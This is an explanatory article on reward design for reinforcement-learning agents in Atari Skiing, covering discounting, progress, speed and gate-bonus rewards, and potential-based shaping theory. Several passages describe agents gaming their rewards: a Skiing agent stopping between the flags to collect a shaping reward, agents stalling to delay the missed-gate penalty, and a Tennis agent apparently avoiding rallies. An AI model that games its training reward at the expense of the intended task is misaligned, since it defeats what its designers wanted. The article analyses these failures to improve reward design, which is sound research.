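The way researchers test agents can turn a nearly random policy into a constant one. During training, a PPO agent samples its actions from its policy's probabilities. In the tests, Delfosse and colleagues had it choose the most probable action every time. Suppose an agent has learned almost nothing and, in every state, gives turning left a 34% probability and each of the other two actions 33%. It would play much like a random agent in training, but would turn left on every step in the tests.

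NGU's result also shows that an agent can start out worse than random play. Badia and colleagues averaged the scores of three training runs and reported the highest average at any point in training. NGU's was −19,818, so its average never reached the level of random play, even at the beginning. An untrained network differs from random play in these tests because it picks the action with the highest estimated value 99% of the time, and those estimates are arbitrary before training.

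### Random play as a baseline

Zero on the human-normalised scale is the score of a random player, and an agent can score lower. In Skiing, a random player keeps changing direction, so it never stays turned across the slope for long and gets to the bottom in about a minute and a half. An agent that always turns the same way can do much worse, although neither uses any knowledge of the game.

In some other games, doing nothing scores higher than playing at random. In Pitfall!, an explorer crosses a jungle in search of treasure, and some of the hazards cost points. Random play averages −229, while MuZero and the R2D2 version with an automatic discount both score exactly 0. An agent can get that score by avoiding hazards without finding any treasure. A score of 0 is about 3% on the human-normalised scale, where random play is 0%.

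In Tennis, random play loses by 23.8 points on average, and the human reference player loses by 8.3. MuZero scores 0, which gives it a human-normalised score of about 154%. Delfosse and colleagues' guided agent also scored 0, with a standard deviation of 0. A skilled player who won some points and lost others would rarely finish level in every game, so it is more likely that the agent completed no points, perhaps because it avoided starting rallies. If so, stalling scored well above the human level in Tennis, although it scored far below random play in Skiing.

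Averages over many games can hide results like these. To stop very high scores from dominating, Badia and colleagues also report a capped human-normalised score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. MuZero's −101% in Skiing then becomes 0%, the same as random play. The capped score is useful for counting the games an agent has failed to learn, but it gives the same 0% to an agent that learned nothing and one whose training made it worse.

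A Skiing score below random play is good evidence that something in training has gone wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have learned that stalling gives a better discounted return, as it can at γ = 0.99. Its value estimates may have become unstable, as in Wang and Ueda's DQN. Or it may have learned almost nothing and repeated one action when tested. The agent is doing well on its training objective only in the first case, where a higher discount factor would remove the incentive to stall.

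A score below random play also doesn't show that the agent can't ski. C-DQN used the same network design and discount factor as DQN and scored 26,000 points more. To find out what went wrong in a particular case, researchers would need to report each run's time on the slope, missed gates, actions and discounted return. If stalling gave the agent a higher discounted return than finishing would have, the training objective favoured stalling. If the return was lower, the rewards already favoured finishing and the agent failed to learn this.

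## Progress and speed rewards in Skiing

With a discount factor of 0.99, a Skiing agent has almost no reason to steer through the gates and can gain by stopping. Added rewards can change this without a higher discount factor, because they arrive within the few seconds that such an agent takes into account. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded their agent based on its distance from the flags, then added a reward for speed when it learned to stop between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* instead used a large bonus for each gate. The agents in both papers scored far above random play, but only those with the gate bonus beat the human reference score.

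### Four kinds of added reward

A progress reward pays the agent for getting closer to a target since the last step:

progress reward = distance one step ago − distance now

Moving away costs as much as moving closer earns, so an agent can't collect points by going back and forth.

A closeness reward depends only on the current distance, and the agent receives it on every step. A speed reward is proportional to the agent's speed towards the finish. An event reward is a fixed amount for a particular event, such as passing through a gate.

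Suppose the gates lie 100 pixels apart in a line straight down the slope, and a moving skier covers 5 pixels per step. The closeness reward is 100 minus the distance to the next gate, the speed reward is 1 point per pixel, and the event reward is 100 points per gate. The table shows each reward's total over 100 steps, without discounting.

| What the skier does | Progress | Closeness | Speed | Event |
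|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through five gates | 500 | 5,250 | 500 | 500 |
| Stops between the flags of the first gate | 100 | 9,050 | 100 | 100 |
| Passes 30 pixels to the side of five gates | 372 | 4,100 | 500 | 0 |

Only the closeness reward is higher for stopping than for skiing on. A skier who stops gets 100 points on every step, while a moving skier gets about half that on average. The other three rewards are zero while the skier stands still.

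The third skier misses every gate but still earns about three-quarters of the full progress reward, because the skier gets closer to each gate before passing beside it. The skier also earns the same speed reward as on a clean run, but no event reward.

A closeness reward can work well when the task is to stay near the target. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. At the start of training, the agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with about every 2,230 for random play. Skiing is different because the skier has to move past each gate.

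### The agent that stopped between the flags

Delfosse and colleagues trained their guided Skiing agent, which took a list of objects as input, by using PPO on a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. They then converted the network into a decision tree. Each of the three training runs lasted 20 million frames, or 5 million decisions. That is enough for 10,000 episodes of 500 decisions but only about 1,100 episodes of five minutes, so an agent that stalls also gets much less practice at finishing.

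The first added reward concerned the two flags of the next gate. For each flag, the paper's formula takes

distance now − distance one step ago

and adds the two results together. If "distance" has its usual meaning, this has the wrong sign, because it pays the agent for moving away from the flags. The text describes the opposite, a reward for progress towards them.

The paper's appendix gives a different formula, the sum of the horizontal distances to the two flags, without subtracting the previous step's sum. This is a closeness reward rather than a progress reward, and its sign also appears to be wrong. The two distances add up to the width of the gate anywhere between the flags and to more outside them, so the agent would earn most by staying as far to one side as possible. With a minus sign, the reward would be the same anywhere between the flags and lower outside them.

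Signed distances don't solve the problem. The paper describes its horizontal and vertical distances as directed, so they may be negative on one side of an object. The sum of two signed horizontal distances is twice the skier's offset from the middle of the gate. This sum is largest at one edge of the course and smallest at the other, so neither rewarding nor penalizing it would make the gate the best place to be.

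Most likely, the formulas in the paper leave out a minus sign. The Pong reward has the same problem. The text describes it as inversely proportional to the distance between paddle and ball, but the formula is the distance itself. The code linked in the paper should show the version used in training.

With the flag reward alone, the agent learned to stop between the flags, as one would expect from the appendix formula with a minus sign. The penalty remains at its minimum while the skier stays in the gate, but once the skier moves on, the next gate becomes the target, and the penalty rises whenever that gate is further to one side.

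A progress reward could also have produced this behaviour, depending on what happens when the target changes. In the example above, the distance to the target falls to zero when the skier reaches a gate, then jumps to 95 pixels one step later, when the next gate becomes the target. If the program subtracts the new distance from the old one, the skier gets −95 for moving on and then 5 points on each of the next 19 steps. These rewards add up to zero, but with γ = 0.99 their discounted total is about −9, so the skier does better by stopping in the gate. To avoid this, the program has to measure both distances to the same gate and restart the comparison when the target changes.

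Even a progress reward without this fault does not remove the game's own incentive to stall. The skier gets no progress reward while standing still, but stalling delays the penalty for missed gates, which comes at the finish. As calculated earlier, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains by never finishing once it has missed two gates.

Delfosse and colleagues report the stopping behaviour and show it in a picture, but they don't give this agent's game score. If the agent stood still until the five-minute limit, it would have scored about −30,000, despite having reached a gate.

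### What the speed reward changes

To get the agent moving again, Delfosse and colleagues added its vertical speed to the reward. The agent then trained on the sum of the flag reward, the speed reward and the game's own reward.

Without discounting, the speed rewards of all complete runs add up to the same total, because every skier who reaches the bottom covers the same vertical distance. A slower skier collects less reward per step but takes more steps. The incentive to hurry therefore comes from discounting and the game's time penalty, while the speed reward mainly distinguishes runs that reach the bottom from runs that don't.

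Its effect on stalling depends on its size. Let s be the speed reward per step for a moving skier, c the time penalty per step and P the gate penalty at the finish, which is n steps away. Skiing on gives a higher discounted return than stopping for good when

s × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) > γⁿ × (P − c/(1 − γ))

The left side is the speed reward the skier collects on the way down, and the right side is what the skier would gain by stopping if there were no speed reward. The table shows the smallest speed reward that meets this condition for γ = 0.99 and c = 6.67.

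| Steps to the finish | After 5 missed gates | After 20 missed gates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 11 | 54 |
| 25 | 64 | 327 |

At the top of the hill, a reward of 1 point per step is enough to make continuing better than stopping, even for a skier who will miss every gate. Near the finish, that reward is too small because the penalty is close. Even with 5 points per step, a skier who has missed five gates gains by stopping at any point in the last 150 steps or so. The agent therefore also has to learn to pass through the gates, which depends on the flag reward.

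The paper's definition of speed is also unclear. The paper calculates an object's velocity from its current and previous positions on the screen. But the skier stays at almost the same height while the hill scrolls past, so the skier's vertical velocity would be close to zero at any speed. The code may measure speed another way, for example from the movement of the flags.

With both added rewards, the agent averaged −6,530 points, or 83% on the human-normalised scale, with a standard deviation of 3,326. This average is more than 16,000 points better than the unguided agent's. It is 2,194 points below the human reference score, equivalent to about 22 seconds or just over four missed gates, although Delfosse and colleagues write that the guided agents reach human scores.

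The spread suggests that some of the agents reached the human level. One standard deviation above the mean is −3,204, which is better than the best possible score listed by Badia and colleagues, so the scores can't be spread evenly around the mean. If two of the three training runs had the same score and the third did worse, the published figures would give about −4,180 for the two and −11,230 for the third. The two would be slightly better than the human reference, while the third would have missed many gates or taken a long time. The paper doesn't give scores for each run, so other combinations are possible.

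The improvement may not come from the added rewards alone, because guidance also changed the agent's input. For Skiing, the researchers removed colours, straight-line distances and several other measurements. They kept positions, orientation, horizontal and vertical distances, velocity and the centre point between objects, and limited the input to the two nearest objects. A smaller input makes it easier for the agent to find the information it needs and reduces computation. The guided agent trained in about seven hours, compared with more than eight and a half for the unguided one.

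Removing inputs can't have been the only cause, because it doesn't change what the agent gains from passing through a gate. With γ = 0.99, the game's own penalty for a missed gate is discounted to less than 1% of its size 500 steps before the finish. The rewards probably gave the agent an incentive to steer, and the shorter input list may have helped it learn how. Guidance didn't help in every game. In Boxing, the guided agent averaged 69.0 points and the unguided one 97.1.

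### A bonus for each gate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* used *HackAtari* to replace the game's reward with one based on three values in the console's memory. In mathematical form, the reward is

reward = −0.5 × |8 − orientation| + 0.01 × speed + 100,000 if the gate counter has changed

The first line of the calculation reads the skier's orientation from memory. The reward drops by half a point for each unit between this value and 8, which appears to be the code for pointing straight downhill. ViGadeomes (2018), in *Submission #5967*, says there are ten ski positions, five on each side, and that the skier goes faster the closer the skis are to vertical. If the values for these positions are consecutive, the largest penalty is about 2.5 points per step. The orientation term overlaps with the speed term because pointing downhill makes the skier faster.

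The next line reads the speed from memory address 14 and multiplies it by 0.01. A reviewer's note on ViGadeomes's page links the same address, written $0E in hexadecimal, to the skier's acceleration. A byte holds at most 255, so this term adds at most 2.55 points per step.

The program then compares the gate counter with its value one step earlier, gives the agent the 100,000 points if the two differ, and saves the new value for the next comparison. Because of how the game appears to store this number, the stored value drops from 32 to 25 when the display changes from 20 to 19. Checking for any change avoids converting these values.

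The code doesn't reset the saved value to 32 when a new game begins. If the counter was lower at the end of the last game, its return to 32 also counts as a change, so the agent gets an unearned 100,000 points. This probably does little harm, because the agent's actions in the new game don't affect the bonus. It would be more serious if the ten parallel games shared one saved value, because the agent would then get bonuses for differences between games. The strong results suggest that each game had its own saved value.

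The gate bonus is far larger than the other terms. Passing all 20 gates earns 2 million points, while the speed term adds less than 1,300 over a 500-step run. The small terms matter mostly early in training, when the agent rarely passes a gate. They reward skiing downhill, which leads the agent to gates. Judging by its score, a random player already passes about three gates in a typical run, so the bonus isn't hard to find.

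These agents trained with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the same values that Delfosse and colleagues used. If the 20 gates are evenly spread over 500 steps, the next gate is never more than 25 steps away. A bonus 25 steps ahead keeps 78% of its value, while a penalty 500 steps ahead keeps 0.7%. When PPO calculates the advantage of an action, it gives the prediction error at a gate ten steps later a weight of 54%. The agent can therefore learn which turns took it through the gate, even though its discount factor is too low for it to learn from the game's own gate penalty.

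The training reward leaves out the game's time penalty, but the agent still has a strong reason to hurry. Just after a gate, with many left, the remaining bonuses have a discounted value of about 350,000 points. Each step of delay reduces this by 1%, or 3,500 points. That is more than a thousand times as much as the speed term can add. This assumes that the program didn't clip the rewards, as clipping would have defeated the purpose of a 100,000-point bonus.

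Discounting also changes how much time a gate is worth. Missing the next gate lowers the discounted bonuses by about as much as a 25-step delay, so the agent has no reason to spend longer than that reaching it. Under the game's scoring, a gate is worth up to 75 steps. The difference hardly matters for an agent that can pass through every gate at full speed, but it could lead a less skilled agent to skip gates it should slow down for.

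### A score better than the supposed optimum

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* trained five kinds of agent for 40 million frames each, with three random seeds, and tested them on the game's original reward. One kind received ordinary greyscale images, and the other four received images with the background removed and the objects shown in different ways.

| Input | Game score | Human-normalised score |
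|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | −3,203.62 | 109% |
| Objects in their original appearance | −3,235.25 | 109% |
| Objects as plain white boxes | −3,263.50 | 108% |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | −3,201.25 | 109% |
| A separate image for each type of object | −3,206.31 | 109% |

The scores are all within about 60 points, or 0.6 seconds, of each other. Even the white boxes, which hid the direction of the skis, had little effect. The agents received the last four images together, so they could work out the skier's direction from the movement.

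The small differences suggest that the type of input matters much less than the reward. Delfosse and colleagues' unguided agents also had the same average score whether they received objects or images.

A score of −3,203.62 is equivalent to a clean run of 32.04 seconds, but Badia and colleagues list −3,272 as the best possible score. The Atari Compendium, a website about the console's games, gives the equivalent time, 32.72 seconds, as the fastest possible on the first course. The supposed optimum may therefore come from players' records rather than a calculation. The same website lists 32.50 seconds as possible on European consoles, but four of the five agents beat that too.

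The agents may have found a faster line down the hill than any player had. The difference could also come from how the experiment measured time. Some Atari programs begin each game with a random number of do-nothing actions, and if the total left out the time penalties for these, the run would appear shorter than it was. The gap of 68 points equals only about ten decisions. A recording that shows the game's clock at the finish would show which explanation is right.

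Missed gates can't explain the gap, because they only lower the score. A run with one missed gate would have to take 27.04 seconds to score −3,203.62, which is more than five seconds below the supposed minimum.

The test conditions were easier than in many other studies because the researchers turned off sticky actions for the main tests, although the agents had trained with them. With sticky actions on, the greyscale agent's score fell from 290 to 148 in Breakout, but only from 67.0 to 66.3 in Bowling. The paper doesn't include a Skiing score with sticky actions. It would probably be lower, because a repeated action could make the skier turn too far just before a gate.

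The paper also reports the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the games. With three seeds and ten games each, up to seven bad games could have no visible effect on this average. But a training run that failed completely would have produced ten bad games, and at least three would have counted toward the average. All three runs for each input must therefore have gone well.

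### Comparing the two rewards

| | Flag and speed reward | Gate bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Delfosse and colleagues | *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* |
| Game's own reward during training | Included | Left out |
| Input | Shortened list of objects | Screen images |
| Training | 20 million frames | 40 million frames |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sticky actions in tests | 25% | None |
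| Average | Mean of all games | Mean of the middle half |
| Game score | −6,530 | −3,203.62 (greyscale images) |
| Human-normalised score | 83% | 109% |

The gate bonus gave the better result, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the 3,300-point gap is due to the reward. The agents with the gate bonus trained for twice as long, and their tests were easier.

There is still good reason to expect a gate bonus to work better. The game counts gates, and the bonus gives the agent the same information much earlier. Without discounting, runs that pass more gates always earn more in bonuses. A reward based on distance to the flags doesn't have this property, because an agent that passes just outside every gate earns much of the progress reward and still receives the full penalty at the end. An agent can also stay close to the flags without ever finishing.

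A gate bonus can be harder to learn from at first than a progress reward. The bonus is the same whether the agent misses a gate by 5 pixels or by 50, so the agent has to pass through some gates by chance before it can learn to aim for them. A progress reward gives the agent feedback on every step about whether it is moving in the right direction. This is a minor advantage in Skiing, where an agent playing randomly passes through enough gates to start learning from the bonus, but it could matter much more with narrower gates.

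It also matters whether the designer rewards gates passed or penalizes gates missed. Suppose a designer moves each 500-point penalty from the finish to the moment the skier misses the gate. Without discounting, the total for every complete run stays the same, and the agent learns about each mistake immediately. But with γ = 0.99, a clean run of 500 steps is only 4.4 points better than never finishing, so an early penalty outweighs the benefit of finishing. On a course with evenly spaced gates, a skier who misses even one gate before the last two would get a higher discounted return by stalling from the start.

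A bonus avoids this problem because the skier can earn more bonuses only by continuing, however many gates the skier has missed.

Neither paper tests the parts of its reward separately. Delfosse and colleagues don't report scores for the flag reward alone, the speed reward alone, or the shortened input with no added reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* doesn't show how its agents perform with only the gate bonus, or with the game's original reward and the same 40 million frames of training. The calculations above suggest that the orientation and speed terms could be left out once the agent passes gates regularly. The most useful comparison would train the same agent with each reward and test it under the same conditions.

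### Progress rewards in racing

Progress rewards suit simulated car and drone racing better than Skiing. Suppose a car earns one point for each metre it advances along the centre line of a track. Over a fixed time, the car with the highest total has gone furthest, which is also what wins the race. A car that stops earns nothing more, and one that drives in circles loses as much as it gains. The designer still has to deal with shortcuts, for example by giving no points for progress made off the track.

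A drone race is more like Skiing because the drone has to fly through gates in order. The designer can reward the drone for getting closer to the next gate and change the target only after it has flown through. If the drone misses the gate, it loses points as it flies away, and it can't earn points for later gates until it has gone back and flown through the one it missed.

This rule wouldn't work in Skiing because the skier can't go back up the slope. After one miss, the target would stay behind the skier and every further step downhill would bring a penalty, so the agent would do best to stop. The program therefore has to move on to the next gate even after a miss, so an agent can miss a gate and keep most of the progress reward it earned on the way there.

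## When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

The flag reward in Skiing led an agent to stop in a gate, so it changed which behaviour earned the most. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of added reward that leaves the best policies unchanged in any game. But "best" means best in discounted return, and when the discount factor is low, a policy with a high discounted return doesn't always get a good game score.

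### The theorem and its proof

The designer begins with a potential, Φ, which is a function that gives each state a number. States that look promising get higher numbers. In Skiing, for example, the potential could be minus the distance to the next gate. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the added reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The agent trains on the sum of this reward and the game's. According to the theorem, any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The potential can be a poor guide to the game, as long as it depends only on the state and its values stay within fixed limits.

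The proof adds up the discounted rewards over an episode:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens for every later state, because the agent gains its potential on arrival and loses the same amount on departure. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

total = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

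If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total added reward approaches −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The table shows three behaviors, with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to minus the distance to a target. An agent that reaches the target stays there and gets no further added reward.

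| Behaviour | Distance at each step | Added rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target | 15, 10, 5, 0 | 6, 5.5, 5 | 15 |
| Starts in the wrong direction | 15, 20, 10, 0 | −3, 11, 10 | 15 |
| Never moves | 15, 15, 15, … | 1.5 on every step | 15 |

The agent that never moves gets a small reward on every step. Without that small reward, standing still would earn less than going to the target, and the added reward would change the order of the policies.

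The same argument works from any state in the middle of an episode. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the result for action values, where shaping changes the optimal Q of each action to the original Q minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action stays the best.

With this kind of added reward, an agent can't raise its total by repeating a loop, although some steps around the loop can still bring a positive added reward (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). A reward without this property once led an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in circles.

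### In what sense the form is necessary

Researchers often describe the potential-based form as necessary as well as sufficient. According to the restatement of the theorem in *Robusta* (2021), if an added reward doesn't have this form, then for some combination of game rules and game reward, no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it.

The claim is only that at least one such game exists, so a reward outside the form may be harmless in the game a designer has in mind. If a skier can reach the finish only by pointing straight downhill all the way, a reward for pointing downhill would leave the best policy unchanged. The same reward would change the best policy on a course with gates to the side. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the original result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies. A designer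 who knows the rules of Skiing therefore has more freedom than the 1999 theorem gives, but has to check each reward against those rules.

Some newer methods use this freedom. Bahrpeyma describes one, Generalized Reward Matching, that subtracts every bonus before the episode ends. The amount it subtracts at each step can depend only on bonuses the agent has already received. Another method, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), uses the agent's own value estimates to correct a bonus whenever it would make a worse action look at least as good as a better one. In Montezuma's Revenge, according to Bahrpeyma, this method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The newer method's guarantee relies on value estimates that can be wrong for much of training.

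### The end of an episode

Most games end, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't disappear. If this term depends on how or when the agent finishes, it can change the best policy. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state. The added reward on the last step is then −Φ(s), which cancels the agent's remaining potential.

Skiing's time penalty matches a potential-based reward on every step except the last. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 667 in every state gives an added reward of 0.99 × 667 − 667 = −6.67 per step, the same as the time penalty. If the potential fell to zero at the finish, the last step would subtract 667 points, and the discounted total would be −667 for a run of any length. The game doesn't subtract those 667 points, so it favours short runs. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*,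 conclude more generally that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy in a game that ends.

They also require a potential of zero when a time limit cuts an episode short, because otherwise the leftover potential stays in the return. But this correction can mislead an agent that is still learning, as happened in one of their own tests. The agent had 250 steps to cross a square grid from one corner to the other and lost one point per step. In some versions, the potential was a large negative number except at the end of the episode, so any ending, including running out of time, brought a large positive reward. Some agents kept going back to where an earlier episode had been cut off.

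The same could happen to a stalled skier. If the potential is minus the distance to the finish and the skier is 1,000 pixels away when the time limit ends the game, the last step brings an added reward of 1,000. If the agent's only input is the screen, it may have no information about how long the game has lasted, so it could learn to assign a high value to standing in that spot.

The proof also fails if the program clips the reward after adding the potential-based term. In the table above, with no game reward, clipping to the range from −1 to 1 would reduce the direct route's total from 15 to 2.71. The agent that never moves would receive 1 on every step, for a total of 10, so standing still would become the best policy.

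### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by using the agent's own value estimates. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. The agent's program has to use the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

The program then uses the same value for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves, so the two still cancel. If it instead values the state at −10 on arrival and −4 on departure, a difference of 6 points remains in the return, apart from discounting.

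This is easy to get wrong in DQN, which stores its experience and reuses it later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored step. If the program keeps the old potential for the state before the step and calculates a new one for the state after it, the cancellation fails. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the added reward has the right form at that moment. But the training problem still changes slightly whenever the potential does, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the agent learns when that happens.

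Potentials that depend on the action can make the agent choose the wrong action. If turning towards a gate has a higher potential than turning away from it, the agent subtracts a different amount from Q for each action, so the action with the highest shaped Q may not be the best one. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* corrects this by having the agent add the potential back before it chooses. A 2015 method converted any added reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts that later work showed this conversion can still alter the best policy. The later work also proposed shrinking the added reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the game's reward alone.

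### Testing the Skiing rewards

None of the added rewards used in Skiing has the exact potential-based form. Three of them come close, because each is the change in some function of the state. They leave out the discount factor:

plain reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = F + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The theorem doesn't cover the last term. The table gives its size at γ = 0.99 on ordinary steps. There is a further difference at the finish, because the exact form also subtracts the remaining potential.

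| Added reward | Matching potential | Extra reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the two flags | Minus the sum of the two distances | −0.6 when the distances add up to 60 pixels |
| Speed | Distance covered so far | +5 halfway down a course of 1,000 units |
| Bonus of 100,000 per gate | 100,000 × gates passed | +1,000 for each gate already passed |

For the progress reward, the extra term is small compared with the time penalty of 6.67 points per step. It acts as a weak closeness reward because the agent loses more per step the further it is from the flags. A full closeness reward based on the same distances would be 100 times as strong.

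The table assumes the progress reward follows the sign described in the text of Delfosse and colleagues' paper. With the sign in the printed formula, the potential would be the distance, and the extra term would reward the agent for being far away. The exact form would leave the best policy unchanged with either sign, although a potential that favours the wrong states would make learning harder.

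The exact form also removes the problem that arises when the next pair of flags becomes the target. In the earlier example, a plain progress reward made going on to the next gate worth about −9. The exact form gives −94.05 when the distance jumps from 0 to 95 pixels, then between 5.9 and 5 on each of the next 19 steps, for a discounted total of zero. Staying in the gate also earns zero, so the added reward gives the agent no reason either to stay or to leave.

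The speed reward changes the task more. Its undiscounted total is the same for every complete run, but with discounting, a faster skier collects more. With γ = 0.99 on a 1,000-unit course, a skier who covers 2 units per step collects about 199 points, and one who covers 1 unit per step collects about 100. The game's own time penalty contributes about 4 points at this discount factor, so the difference of 99 points is more than twenty times as large.

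At that strength, the agent can gain more by hurrying than by passing gates. For the faster skier, a one-step delay at the top of the hill loses about 2 points of speed reward. Missing a gate loses only 3.3 points there, because the penalty comes 500 steps later. With only the speed reward and the game's reward, the agent should miss a gate rather than spend two extra steps on it. Under the game's scoring, missing a gate is as bad as losing 75 steps. The speed reward therefore needs to be paired with another reward that makes passing the gates worth the extra steps.

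This calculation assumes that the reward measures speed down the hill. If the code used the skier's height on the screen, as Delfosse and colleagues' definition implies, the rewards would add up to the final height minus the starting height, which is a few pixels at most. That reward could hardly have got a stopped agent moving. The agent did start moving, so the code probably measured the hill's scrolling in some way, unless the improvement had another cause.

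With the exact form of the gate bonus, the agent would gain 99,000 points for the first gate, lose 1,000 on every step after that, and lose 100,000 at the finish, for a discounted total of zero. The agents trained with the gate bonus received no game reward, so under the exact form every policy would have had the same return and the agents would have had nothing to learn.

### Why the exact form would not stop stalling

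These departures from the theorem probably helped in Skiing. With γ = 0.99, the game's own reward already favours stalling once the skier has missed two gates. Potential-based shaping preserves the order of the policies, so stalling would still be favoured.

A potential of −500 for each gate missed so far makes this visible. It seems a natural choice because it moves the gate penalty from the finish to the moment of the miss. When the skier misses the first gate, the added reward is −495. At the finish, the potential returns to zero, and the agent gets back 500 points per missed gate, which cancels the game's penalty. In between, however, the agent receives an added reward on every step:

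0.99 × (−500) + 500 = 5 points per missed gate

With two missed gates, that is 10 points per step, more than the 6.67 points the agent loses for time. An agent standing still now gains 3.33 points per step, and never finishing is worth 333 points. In the original game, the agent loses 667 points by never finishing and 1,000 points plus a little for time by finishing. Never finishing is better by the same amount with and without shaping.

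A clean run also remains only 4.4 points better than never finishing, measured from the top of the hill. Shaping could help an agent find that run sooner, but it couldn't increase the run's advantage over never finishing. To do that, the designer has to raise the discount factor or add a reward that changes the order of the policies. The gate bonus and the speed reward both change that order, and they brought the discounted objective closer to the game score.

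### Shaping as a set of starting values

Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. One agent receives the added reward and starts with every Q-value at zero. The other receives only the game's reward and starts with Q equal to Φ(s) for every action. Given the same experience, their estimates always differ by Φ(s).

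In the example below, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, the game's reward is −5, and the agent moves from a state with a potential of −10 to one with a potential of −5. The added reward is 0.9 × (−5) + 10 = 5.5.

| | With shaping | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0 | −10 |
| Reward for the step | −5 + 5.5 = 0.5 | −5 |
| Best estimate in the next state | 0 | −5 |
| Value suggested by this experience | 0.5 | −5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −9.5 |
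| New estimate | 0.25 | −9.75 |

The new estimates still differ by 10, and each agent has moved its estimate up by 0.25. The two agents will choose the same actions as long as their choices depend only on which Q is highest, apart from occasional random actions. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same for neural networks or for every learning rule. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training.

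A similar relation holds for the prediction errors in PPO. With the added reward, each error is

δ = reward + γ(V(next state) + Φ(next state)) − (V(current state) + Φ(current state))

This is the error PPO would calculate without shaping if its value estimate were V + Φ. A potential that drops when the skier misses a gate therefore gives PPO a large error at that moment, before the value network has learned anything about gates. The agent can then connect the miss with the turn that caused it, so the potential can help with credit assignment without changing the best policy.

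### How the potential affects learning speed

Wiewiora's result also explains why an added reward can change learning even when it leaves the best policies unchanged. An agent's first estimates determine which actions it tries and repeats, so they affect what experience it gets. The theorem covers only which policies are best, and an agent with limited training may never reach them. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a very poor potential can slow learning and waste exploration.

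The best potential in principle is the optimal value function, which gives each state the highest return the agent can expect from there. With this potential, every optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) notes that the optimal value of every state then becomes zero, so the agent only has to learn the values of the worse actions. However, a designer would need to have solved the game already to know the optimal value function.

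Even this potential isn't enough if the starting estimates are wrong. Müller and Kudenko tested it with a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at zero, the agent learned quickly, but its results took much longer to settle. They settled sooner with starting values of 0.01. With starting values of −1 or 1, the agent didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps. At −1, a poor first action can look better than all the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it.

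There are some theoretical reasons to expect faster learning with a good potential or another well-chosen added reward. Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong measured delay by the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that carries information about it. According to Bahrpeyma's summary of their 2003 result, when the reward horizon is short, learning time can depend on the size of a critical part of the task rather than on all its states. In Skiing, a bonus for each gate cuts this horizon from up to 500 decisions to about 25.

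In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience needed by agents that explore by seeking out unfamiliar states. Their experiments agreed with the theory. The proof covers only those rewards and that kind of algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee that a designer's reward for Skiing will speed up PPO.

Delfosse and colleagues estimated how rarely a random player scores in Pong. To score, the player has to hit the ball with one of the three-pixel strips at the ends of the paddle, which happens in 6 of 156 possible positions. The opponent fails to return such a shot about 78% of the time, so each attempt has about a 3% chance of winning a point. A random player therefore needs about 33 attempts to score, or about 2,000 steps at roughly 60 steps per attempt.

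The measured average for random play was 2,230 steps, close to this estimate. With the closeness reward, which the theorem doesn't cover, the average fell to about 820, so the agent received the game's reward 2.7 times as often. But Delfosse and colleagues measured how soon an agent scores early in training, and an agent that scores sooner won't necessarily need 2.7 times less training to play well.

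### Scaling and shifting the potential

In theory, multiplying the potential by a constant or adding a constant to it makes no difference to the best policy, as long as it stays at zero in final states. In practice both can decide whether an agent learns. With a positive potential, the reward for a small improvement can be negative. Müller and Kudenko give the smallest improvement that avoids this:

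smallest improvement = (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s)

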